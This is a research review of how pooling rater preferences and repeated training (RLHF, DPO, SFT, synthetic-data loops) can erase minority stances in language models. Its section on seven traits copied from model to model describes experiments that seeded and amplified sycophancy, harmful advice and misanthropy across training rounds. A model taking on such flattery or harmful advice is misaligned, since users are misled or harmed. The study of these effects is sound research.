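Pooling is less harmful when disagreement resembles random noise. The reward model ranks answers correctly if people's deviations from the average benefit are independent of one another and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The question about the father violates this condition because people who value family care will deviate in opposite directions on the care home and the daughter's house.

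### Disagreement behind the totals

Pooled votes, however many there are, do not distinguish two opposed groups from people who all waver in the same way. A 60–40 vote for the care home could come from either, or from a population in which 80% choose it three times in four and 20% never do.

The position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled pairwise votes are not enough to determine both how large the groups are and what each one wants. In a simulation with two groups whose preferences on five attributes were opposed, the two sides cancelled out and the fitted model learned almost no preference. It predicted the pooled votes well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but its error within each group was about eight times as large, which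 a developer who looked only at the overall fit would not have seen.

Rankings of three or more replies can remove the ambiguity. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that even incomplete rankings are enough.

Few public datasets let researchers study disagreement on the same item. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tried to compare groups of raters in three datasets. HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores without rater identities, and in PRISM no two people rated the same item. The comparison was possible only in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so an expert "majority" depended on a tie-breaking rule about half the time.

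Some of this disagreement is error, but developers cannot remove the error just by excluding careless raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's answers varied within a theme, relative to random answering. Most raters were more consistent than chance, and consistency varied continuously across raters, with no separate cluster of bad ones. A minority vote alone is therefore not evidence of a mistake or of a settled conviction.

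### The dispute over average utility

Researchers disagree about how much harm pooling does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by distortion: the highest average utility that a model could achieve, divided by the average utility it does achieve, in the worst case. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(c · (u(x) − u(y))). The number c expresses how reliably choices follow utilities. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the price of the KL penalty.)

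Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose c is 5, and moving in with the daughter is worth 1 to a fifth of people and nothing to the rest. The rest value each of many other arrangements at 0.1, and the fifth values those at nothing. The few who want the daughter's house choose it almost every time, while the others reject it only slightly more often than not, so every comparison comes out at almost exactly 50–50. The daughter's house has an average utility of 0.20 and each alternative 0.08, but the votes do not distinguish them. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

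(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

which is about 2.5 for c = 5. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches this limit. It trains a model so that no permitted alternative would beat it on average in comparisons.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at most the square of that limit, or 6.4 for c = 5. With a constraint, the worst case can grow exponentially with c. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which most comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare comparisons between the two answers the reference model does give, and it ranks these two in the wrong order. Training then settles on an answer that only a tiny minority values.

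Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss is not inherent in RLHF. They analyse a version with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a score can be, and attribute the loss to the mismatch between the replies in the preference data and those the reference model generates. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to c times the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

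The two papers, which share an author, Haghtalab, are compatible. Gölz and colleagues noted that their example relied on a mismatch and left open what happens without one. In light of the reply, the exponential result is a warning about pipelines with such a mismatch. Fresh comparisons of the current model's responses, which Meta collected in each round for Llama 3, should keep the mismatch small, but old comparisons or comparisons of another company's responses may not.

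### Minorities behind a good average

A model can achieve the best possible average utility while giving a minority nothing, so neither paper is about protecting minorities. Suppose 90% of people value the care home at 1 and the daughter's house at 0.5, while the other 10% value them at 0 and 1. A model that always recommends the care home has an average utility of 0.9. One that always recommends the daughter's house has 0.55, and any mixture falls in between. The first model has a distortion of 1, the best possible value, even though a tenth of its users get no benefit.

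Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make the same point about NLHF, whose guarantee covers the population but not its subgroups. They tested NLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. A method that could serve different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. Coffee preferences are a mild test, and conflicts over family duty could produce larger gaps.

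Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern with ratings of language models. They repeatedly drew small groups of PRISM participants, let each group choose the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, models chosen by groups of 100 white participants suited the whole population better than models chosen by 100 representative participants, but suited non-white participants less well. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice in a set of up to four.

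### An experiment with raters, scales and disagreement

Ali and colleagues had participants rate 1,761 replies to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then trained seven open models with DPO on different versions of these ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

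The choice of raters affected how models behaved. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher on it than those trained on Black participants'. However, agreement within each group was low, so a demographically balanced pool does not guarantee a balanced range of views.

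The handling of the ratings made a larger difference. The table shows how much each treatment reduced the toxicity score relative to the untrained models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | 0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | 0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average per reply | 0.229 |
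| Five-point scale, majority vote | 0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rater chosen per reply | 0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only replies with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But part of the advantage of keeping all ratings could come from having more data, since each reply had about three raters and keeping every rating gives roughly three times as many examples as a majority vote. Requiring full agreement discards most of the data, because raters disagreed on 85% of the replies. The fairest comparison is between the average and the majority vote, which both give about one label per reply, and the average still did 45% better. The experiment shows that the way developers combine votes changes a model. However, a fall in toxicity does not show that a minority stance survived, so it remains unclear whether keeping disagreement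 would have preserved an answer like B.

### Values that reward models inherit

Reward models get their biases from the pre-trained language models they are built on as well as from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading public reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap divided by the typical spread) of 0.40 to 0.43.

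Public reward models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two families narrowed early in training, but with 77,000 preference pairs it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Overcoming most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Other researchers had trained a pair of reward models with a method that preserves more of the original language model, and these showed a striking gap even after more than 630,000 pairs.

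The tests used one-word answers and focused on two kinds of value, so they do not show how a reward model would score full replies about the father. They do suggest that something besides votes influences a reward model's scores, especially when votes are few, as they were for Nemotron-4's reward model. But results from models with two or three billion parameters may not hold for one with 340 billion. If Christian and colleagues are right, two developers could hire the same raters and still select for different stances because they started from different base models.

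### A preference for typical text

Raters may also favour the kind of text that models already tend to write. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarise a 2025 finding by another group that when two replies are equally correct, raters tend to prefer the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. Even a reward model that predicted raters' preferences perfectly would then reward conventional replies.

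Such a preference would strengthen selection against rare stances. Suppose it adds a · log π_ref(y) to the reward of each reply, where a measures its strength. The best model then becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

If raters like answers A and B equally in every other respect, training raises the odds of B to the power 1 + a/β. Without the preference for typical text, B would keep its 10% share. If a equals β, its odds would fall from 1:9 to 1:81, and its share to 1.2%. This calculation assumes that raters favour common stances, but the finding is about whole replies. If raters only prefer familiar wording, a model could recommend the daughter's house in ordinary prose, and B would lose little of its share.

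## Experiments that train a model towards one side of a disagreement

Data on raters show which way selection pushes a model, but not what the model retains afterwards. To find out, researchers can train a model towards one side of a disagreement, then test what it answers by default and whether it can still take the other side on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did this for six cultural values in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*

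### Six values, each trained in both directions

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers each. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The dilemmas cover six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism. Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model towards each of the two poles of every dimension, for twelve runs per model and setting. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. Except in some RLHF runs, every training example favoured the same pole. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing.

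Training used only multiple-choice questions, but the tests also asked for answers in the model's own words. The prompt named no perspective in the default condition, while in the steering condition it described one pole as a principle and told the model to follow that principle without exception. A multiple-choice question counted as steerable only if the model chose correctly under the instructions for both poles. Another language model rated the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the side in question.

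### The default moves first

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 during SFT, averaged over the twelve runs.

| Training updates | Free text: default agreement with the trained side | Free text: agreement with the other side on request | Multiple choice: steerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.28 | 88% |
| 48 | 5.54 | 5.94 | 27% |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | 4.89 | 0.7% |
| End of training | 6.09 | 5.12 | 0.9% |

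After 48 updates, less than 4% of the training, the models' default position in free text had made nearly three quarters of its total shift by update 1,314. Their ability to argue the other side had declined by only a quarter as much as it eventually would. Multiple-choice steerability fell much faster. At update 1,314, the models picked the trained side's option on almost every question, whatever the instruction. When asked to argue the other side in their own words, however, they still leaned towards that side on average.

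The effects carried over to topics that the training did not cover. On questions about work and about family, the final models chose the trained side 99% of the time, and only 1% of the questions were steerable. Selecting against a stance on one topic can therefore suppress related stances on topics that no rater judged.

With DPO, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting of the penalty β, but more than 80% of questions stayed steerable at β = 2, compared with fewer than 25% at β = 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β used here.) With RLHF, the models chose the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and on 90% at β = 0.02.

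The free-text results for RLHF are harder to explain by pressure alone. Models lost more steerability the longer they trained, but a weaker penalty did not make the loss worse. Models trained at β = 0.1 ended with an average steering score of 4.31, and those trained at β = 0.001 ended with 5.38. Part of the loss may therefore be general degradation from repeated updates rather than a direct result of the reward. Each setting had only one run, so chance may also have contributed.

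In some RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues introduced disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. With 25% reversed, the reward model still preferred the majority's side on nearly every question, and at the weakest penalty the default moved about as far as with unanimous labels (93% against 92%). With 45% reversed, the default reached 70%. Dissent in a quarter of the labels thus gave the minority side almost no protection, which fits the earlier calculations of how a weak penalty amplifies small reward gaps. Because the labels were reversed at random, these runs do not show what happens when a group of raters dissents consistently on particular topics.

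### "Can't" or "won't"

A model that fails to take the other side may be unable to identify the answer that side calls for, or may identify it and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To distinguish the two, they showed the model a question, its two answers and a description of one pole, and asked which answer matched the description. The prompt was otherwise the same as in the steering test. They counted a question as recognised only if the model matched both poles correctly.

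Recognition fell along with steerability, from 76% to 11% in the final Llama models. The model also no longer recognised most of the questions on which steering failed, and only a small share of the failures looked like refusals. By this test, steering failed mainly because the models could no longer do what was asked.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability on the test questions rose from near zero to over 90%. They ended at 94% and 95%, while the models still chose the originally trained side by default on 90% of questions. The average steering score in free text also rose to 6.63, above the original 6.28. But in one of the twelve runs, the default rate of choosing the trained side fell to 35%, and another run produced mostly unusable free-text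 answers. This extra training restores access to a view without making it appear unprompted. For the default itself, the same paper proposes stance-distribution matching, which trains towards a chosen mix of stances.

"Can't" is too strong for what the test shows. Random guessing would get both poles right on 25% of questions, so a score of 11% points to a systematic habit. A model that had learned to always pick the trained side from such a pair of answers would score zero, even if it still understood both. The free-text results support this explanation, because models that failed nearly every multiple-choice steering test could still argue the other side.

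A second experiment further weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steerability. Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT runs with American survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, as expected, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition cannot explain the fall in steerability there. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%. The evidence that this training restores steerability therefore seems stronger than the evidence that lost recognition caused the decline.

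The multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, but some trained models gave both letters very little probability. This makes the multiple-choice figures for RLHF less certain. It matters less for the main SFT result, because steerability was also below 1% in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability.

### Carried or gone

A recessive allele affects only animals with two copies, so animals with one copy carry it without showing the trait. If the allele's frequency is 10% and animals mate at random, 1% of them show the trait and another 18% carry one copy. If a breeder removed every animal with the trait, none left in that generation would show it, but nine tenths of the copies would remain.

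Default answers cannot show whether a language model still carries a variant, as the DPO models illustrate. Their defaults were almost equally one-sided at β = 2 and at β = 0.05, but one set of models could still take the other side on most questions, while the other set could do so on few. Judged by default answers alone, both sets would have seemed to have lost that side. Several further tests can narrow down what has happened.

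| Test | What success indicates | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Default answers | The variant is in ordinary use | It may be hidden or gone |
| A request for the view, in free text and multiple choice | Users can still obtain it | The model may not understand the view, may refuse, or may have a habit tied to the format |
| A recognition question | The model can match answers to the view | A habit of choosing one side can mask this ability |
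| Measurements of internal activity | Information about the view is still present | The measurement may look in the wrong place |
| A short period of retraining | The variant is easy to restore | The variant may be gone, or the retraining unsuitable |

Retraining is persuasive evidence that a model still had a hidden stance only if the experiment includes a control. A model that relearns a stance after a few updates may have had it all along, or the stance may be easy to learn. In the survey experiment, recognition training made the models more steerable than they had been before any one-sided training, so it must have taught them something new. A better test would give the same retraining to a comparable model that never had the ability and check whether it learns more slowly.

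Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, used an artificial language whose rules they knew, which let them distinguish more closely between hidden behaviour and lost behaviour. They trained small models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own writing. But when the start of a text used those rules, the models still interpreted it correctly and predicted what came next. Inside the network, a phrase built with an omitted rule still produced nearly the same activity as a synonymous phrase built with the retained rules. The models' ability to interpret and continue such text declined only after far more training, in some comparisons hundreds or thousands of times as many steps.

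The time until the models stopped using the deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, while the time until the internal traces eroded was inversely proportional to its square. A learning rate ten times smaller would delay the first change tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Luo and colleagues attribute the erosion to random noise that accumulates over many updates, and they could delay or prevent it by pulling the weights back towards their original values. They saw a similar separation between the two changes in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) also distinguishes a shared loss of access to old facts from a slower erosion of each fact. Neither study concerns moral or political views, so the timescales for a stance could be quite different.

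When models are trained in rounds, a hidden variant passes from one model to the next only through the weights. If developers continue from the last model's weights, the next model inherits the variant, though further updates may gradually erode it. If they restart from an older checkpoint and carry over only the generated text, the new model has only what the checkpoint preserved, because the variant doesn't appear in the text. Recessive alleles are different because a parent can pass them on whether or not they show.

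### Ordinary preference data

Dierking and colleagues chose training data that would push as hard as possible in one direction. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, instead followed models through training on widely used public datasets. They asked 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five replies to each question at intervals during training. GPT-4o estimated how likely each reply was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. In a check of 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed with its classification 92% of the time.

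SFT quickly set most of the stances. A small Llama 3 model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive. These shifts matched the datasets, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to the older OpenAI model that wrote them. The older model's refusals thus led to a neutral stance in the new model, although nobody had selected the data for its values.

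Preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as "minimal to no", which is somewhat too strong, since one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. Most of the reported shifts were smaller, though. The researchers found that the chosen and rejected replies in these datasets usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. This plausibly explains the smaller shifts, because such pairs give the model little direct signal about which stance to take.

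### When the pairs differ in values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting replies and others to prefer the opposing ones. With DPO, the Llama model that had started from WildChat moved 53 points towards support on immigration when trained on the supporting side, and 46 points towards opposition when trained on the opposing side. On abortion, the corresponding shifts were 84 and 90 points. Preference training can therefore move a model's default stance a long way when the paired replies differ in stance.

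The other methods seemed to move values less. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, raised support on immigration by 15 points, and PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, left it unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues attribute these differences to the methods' objectives, but DPO also had a learning rate twenty times higher than the other two. PPO did not always preserve earlier values. In the appendix results for models that started from Alpaca, PPO training against a value raised opposition by 16 to 54 points, depending on the topic. Those results need checking, because the paper reports identical shifts for a Llama and a Qwen model.

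### Reconciling the two studies

The studies agree that SFT can change a model's default within a small fraction of training. They seem to disagree about preference training, but they used different data for it. Every pair in Dierking and colleagues' experiments contrasted a value with its opposite, whereas the replies in most pairs from the standard datasets hardly differed in values. Preference training moves a model towards a stance when the chosen replies take that stance more often than the rejected ones do.

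Comparisons between the training stages of open models fit this account. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small OLMo 2 model scored 59.1% on a stereotype test after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% after reinforcement learning. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a sharp change at the DPO stage in another OLMo model, whose preference pairs ranked an assistant's conduct, but no such change in a sister model whose pairs ranked the quality of reasoning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models trained with SFT alone behaved much like the production versions on safety tests, but warns against assuming the same of other model families.

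*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and DPO on the same survey questions, using training sets that mixed the majority answers of two groups in eleven proportions. The starting points were Llama models whose agreement with Democrats over Republicans ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them to equal agreement with the two parties. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they started, as the odds formula predicts for an even vote. Balanced preference data may stop a lean from growing, but SFT data are better suited to reversing it.

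Their results are another sign that models with similar defaults can respond differently depending on their earlier training. Among models that leaned Republican after two stages, an intervention meant to override that lean flipped 10% of answers if the first stage had been neutral, and 2% if it had already leaned Republican. The groups were broad, so models in the second group may simply have had stronger final leanings.

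Standard preference data therefore threaten minority stances less than the one-sided experiments suggest, but a pipeline with several rounds can also lose them in another way. With rejection sampling, even a slight preference for one side in the reward model changes the proportions of stances in the next round's SFT data. Liu and colleagues found that SFT can exaggerate an imbalance in its data when the model answers without reasoning first.

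Neither main study tested such a loop. Dierking and colleagues trained on artificial dilemmas with one value at stake, and ran each configuration once. The main SFT pattern appeared for both poles of all six dimensions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but single runs cannot measure drift. Bhatia and colleagues used more realistic data but measured only defaults, in three categories too broad to distinguish the daughter's house from the live-in carer. Their method also could not show whether a model that had stopped suggesting either option could still do so on request.

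## Experiments that repeat training over many rounds

A minority stance that survives one round of training can still disappear after several, so researchers repeat the whole training cycle to see how the effects accumulate. So far they have mostly tracked personality traits and types of images, rather than opinions on which people disagree.

The early experiments did not use raters. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models collapse when trained repeatedly on data generated by earlier models. According to Gilestro's summary, rare content vanished first and later models drifted towards their own most common behaviour, but the models degraded only slightly when 10% of the original data was kept. Later experiments varied what passes from one round to the next and who or what selects it.

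### Seven traits copied from model to model

In each run, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen or Llama model on a small set of examples of one unusual trait. This seeded model then produced the training data for the next model, and so on, in some runs for 20 rounds. The seven traits were a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), misanthropy, harmful advice, and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in round four or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

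| Training | Starting point of each round | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the previous model's advice to users | The initial model | The trait persisted or faded |
| Training on documents the previous model wrote | The initial model | The trait persisted or faded, and grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO, preferring the previous model's replies | The previous round's weights | The trait often grew |
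| DPO, preferring the previous model's replies | The initial model | The trait rarely grew |

The document trials covered only bliss, harmful advice and pessimism about NVIDIA, because the other traits are hard to define outside a conversation. Of the 12 amplifications, five were of bliss, five were of pessimism about NVIDIA and two were of harmful advice. Roe and colleagues call repeated fine-tuning "mostly idempotent", meaning that repeating it mostly has no further effect.

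The few cases of amplification in SFT were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed set contained 24 examples and each round passed on 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it had nearly disappeared by the sixth round. Roe and colleagues also repeated several runs that had shown amplification, changing only the random numbers used in sampling and training. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the same seeded model, but in only one of 170 runs that also retrained the seeded model.

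The second figure partly reflects failed seeding, which left many retrained models with little of the trait to pass on. For hopelessness, increasing the seed set from 14 to 16 examples moved the seeded model from the 5% threshold for the trait to the 40% threshold. When a trait did grow, the text usually deteriorated, and one superstitious model ended up writing mostly emojis.

The evidence is mixed. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which the political bias of GPT-2, a much older model, grew as it was retrained on political documents it had written. They also cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that, in a simplified model of learning, repeated training amplifies a model's initial biases. A trait added by fine-tuning is different, because the initial model's own tendencies work against it.

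### Samples per round

The number of samples per round had a large effect on whether a trait lasted. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 samples, but traits could increase sharply or fade with only a few dozen.

Drift would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a trait appears in half of a model's replies and each new model exactly copies the proportion in its training sample. After six rounds, the proportion would typically have moved by 21 percentage points with 30 samples per round, 8 points with 250, and 4 points with 1,000. A rise of at least 15 points would occur in about one run in four with 30 samples per round, and in about one in 20,000 with 1,000. The differences between runs that used the same setup but different random numbers also fit drift. The comparison is rough because the scores measure how strongly replies express a trait, not the share of replies that express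 it.

But drift cannot be the whole explanation. Starting from one half, it would produce large rises as often as large falls, whereas the traits mostly held steady or faded. Incomplete copying is a likely reason for the fading. Every SFT or document round in the main experiments restarted from an initial model that showed little of the trait, and a few dozen examples may not have been enough to raise the new model to its predecessor's level. If each model reached 80% of that level, only 26% of the original strength would remain after six rounds.

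Larger samples also meant more training steps, since the batch size stayed the same. The experiments therefore do not show whether traits lasted because the samples were more representative or because the models trained for longer. Researchers could separate these explanations by training repeatedly on the same 30 examples for as many steps as a run with 1,000 examples takes.

The same pull towards the initial model would help preserve a minority stance that the initial model already has, but not one that a developer introduced during post-training.

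### When preference training continues from the last model

In the DPO experiments, each preferred reply came from the latest model and each rejected reply came from the initial model. This simulates users who always prefer the newest version. When training continued from the previous round's weights, bliss and superstitious optimism grew from round to round and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew at all. Superstitious optimism grew in every run of the main experiment that used 80 or more pairs per round.

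The growth mostly disappeared when every round restarted from the initial model, even though the preferred replies still came from the latest model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, and its scores stopped rising after the second round.

The contrast fits the earlier calculations for moving and fixed reference models. Roe and colleagues used each round's starting model as the reference for the KL penalty, so the reference moved in the continued runs and stayed fixed in the others. Because the starting weights and the reference changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. A run that continued from the latest weights but kept the original reference would help separate them.

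Continuing training from the previous round's weights was not enough by itself to make a trait grow. When Roe and colleagues kept training one model on its own documents, without preference pairs, they found no significant amplification. With DPO, each round also pushed the model away from replies that showed less of the trait. The traits grew even when the rejected replies came from the model two rounds back, which differed less from the latest one.

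In the continued DPO runs, early models scored about the same as the initial model, but later ones could become extremely superstitious. Selection can make a rare behaviour dominant, and a developer who tested the model only after the first round could miss the change. A general measure of variety might not reveal the change either. Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, and found that it rose at first as the trait grew and fell sharply only in runs whose text became much less coherent.

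Every comparison in these runs favoured the latest model, so there were no dissenting raters. The runs show that a consistent preference can build up over rounds, but they don't show what happens if 40% of users consistently prefer the older replies.

### Why some networks lose variants faster than others

Gilestro counted variants directly, using an image generator trained on handwritten digits. The images fell into thirty kinds, ten digits in three stroke thicknesses, and some kinds were rare. In each generation, he trained a new network only on the previous network's images and used a separate classifier to identify which kinds remained. After fifteen generations, only a single blurred shape was left. When real digits instead made up about 10% of each generation's data, all thirty kinds survived. He ran four replicates.

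The collapse was faster than drift alone would cause, because this generator concentrates on common outputs. One way to model this is to raise each frequency to a power slightly above one and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With a power of 1.1, a 10% stance competing with a single alternative would fall to 8.2% after one round and to about 0.01% after fifteen. This would happen even with unlimited samples and no raters, so the generator itself has the same effect as selection in favour of the majority.

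Gilestro's sequence generators, a recurrent and a feedforward network, lost variants more slowly than drift predicts because of the smoothing described earlier. If such a network spread 1% of its probability evenly over the eleven stances on the father, a stance missing from the sample would still get 0.09% and have a 17% chance of appearing among the next 200 replies. These networks also preserved items that the real data did not contain.

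Language models could deviate from the formula in either direction, and how developers sample replies also affects the result. Roe and colleagues sampled replies for their DPO rounds at a temperature of 0.8. If a stance depended on a single token, this would raise its odds to the power 1.25, reducing its share from 10% to 6% before anyone rated a reply. Sampling can therefore make a pipeline concentrate on common answers even if the network itself does the opposite.

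In another experiment, Gilestro trained small language models for six generations, adding a new skill in each. Every training set contained 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of earlier ones. In lineages that he never merged with others, accuracy on the first skill went from 85% to 88%. This shows that a model can retain earlier skills over several generations when its training data keeps including real examples of them. However, the tasks had correct answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about contested views.

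### Loops in which users select the data

Ferbach and colleagues included a selection step in their training loops. They started with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten equally common classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 pictures, and an image classifier standing in for the users selected 2,500 of them for training. When the classifier favoured pictures that looked like airplanes, the generator's output collapsed to airplanes.

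A second experiment is more relevant to minority stances, because the simulated users had no favourite class. They preferred any picture that the classifier could identify with confidence. The classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which an allele that makes no difference to its carriers can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome. In preference training, raters who reward fluent, confident answers could likewise push out a stance that the model expresses less well, even if none of them objects to it.

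Real data limited this effect, and the class proportions stayed roughly equal when real data made up two thirds of the training set. The average reward rose before levelling off, so the loop still responded to the users' preferences.

Wei and colleagues let their simulated users' tastes shift towards the generator's output. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

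The airplane and cat runs are weak evidence about the effect of shifting tastes. The simulated users changed so slowly that their original taste kept 82% of its weight after 20 rounds, and Ferbach and colleagues had already found the same collapse with a fixed taste for airplanes. Faster adaptation did not change the overall pattern. Wei and colleagues also ran a text version with GPT-2 and news stories in four categories, and report that it supported their theory.

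They then tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output when users initially preferred airplanes. The table gives the four classes' shares after 20 rounds.

| Real data added | Share of training set | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 50% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 80% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
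| Mixture designed to protect the four classes | 33% | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed mixture met the goal with less real data, but it harmed classes that were not on the protected list. Under Wei and colleagues' formula, each protected class needs about 24% of the real pictures, which leaves about 3% for the other six classes combined. Airplanes did not need real data because users liked them, but users did not favor cats or deer, and those classes had little real data to maintain them.

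### Two groups with different tastes

In these loops, all users shared the same taste at any one time. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, instead simulated two groups that favoured different classes of CIFAR-10 images. Each selection followed the taste of one group, drawn at random with a set probability, such as 30% for one group and 70% for the other. Unlike a pooled reward model, this method lets the minority decide some selections.

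They prove that when the two groups' tastes are sharply opposed and each selection offers many candidates, each group's favourite settles at a share of the output close to that group's share of the selections. A group that makes 30% of the selections would thus keep its favourite at about 30% of the output, without any real data.

Smaller groups fared much worse in the image experiment. The table shows the reported entropies as effective numbers of classes, so ten equally common classes would score 10.

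| Smaller group's share of selections | Entropy of classes | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.098 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 0.791 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 0.036 | 1.04 |
| 20% | 0.113 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 0.032 | 1.03 |

If two classes had survived in a ratio of 70 to 30, the entropy would have been 0.61. The measured value of 0.036 means that all classes other than the most common one together made up at most about 0.6% of the output. A group with nearly a third of the selections therefore lost almost everything it preferred. The slightly higher figure at 20% suggests some random variation, but the gap between 40% and 30% is large.

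Several things could explain why the experiment fell so far short of the theory. The classifier may have given each group's favourite some credit under the other group's taste, or the generator may have concentrated on common outputs, as Gilestro's did. The number of candidates could also matter, since by the earlier calculation a rare favourite of a 30% minority becomes more common only if each selection offers more than three candidates. Entropy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

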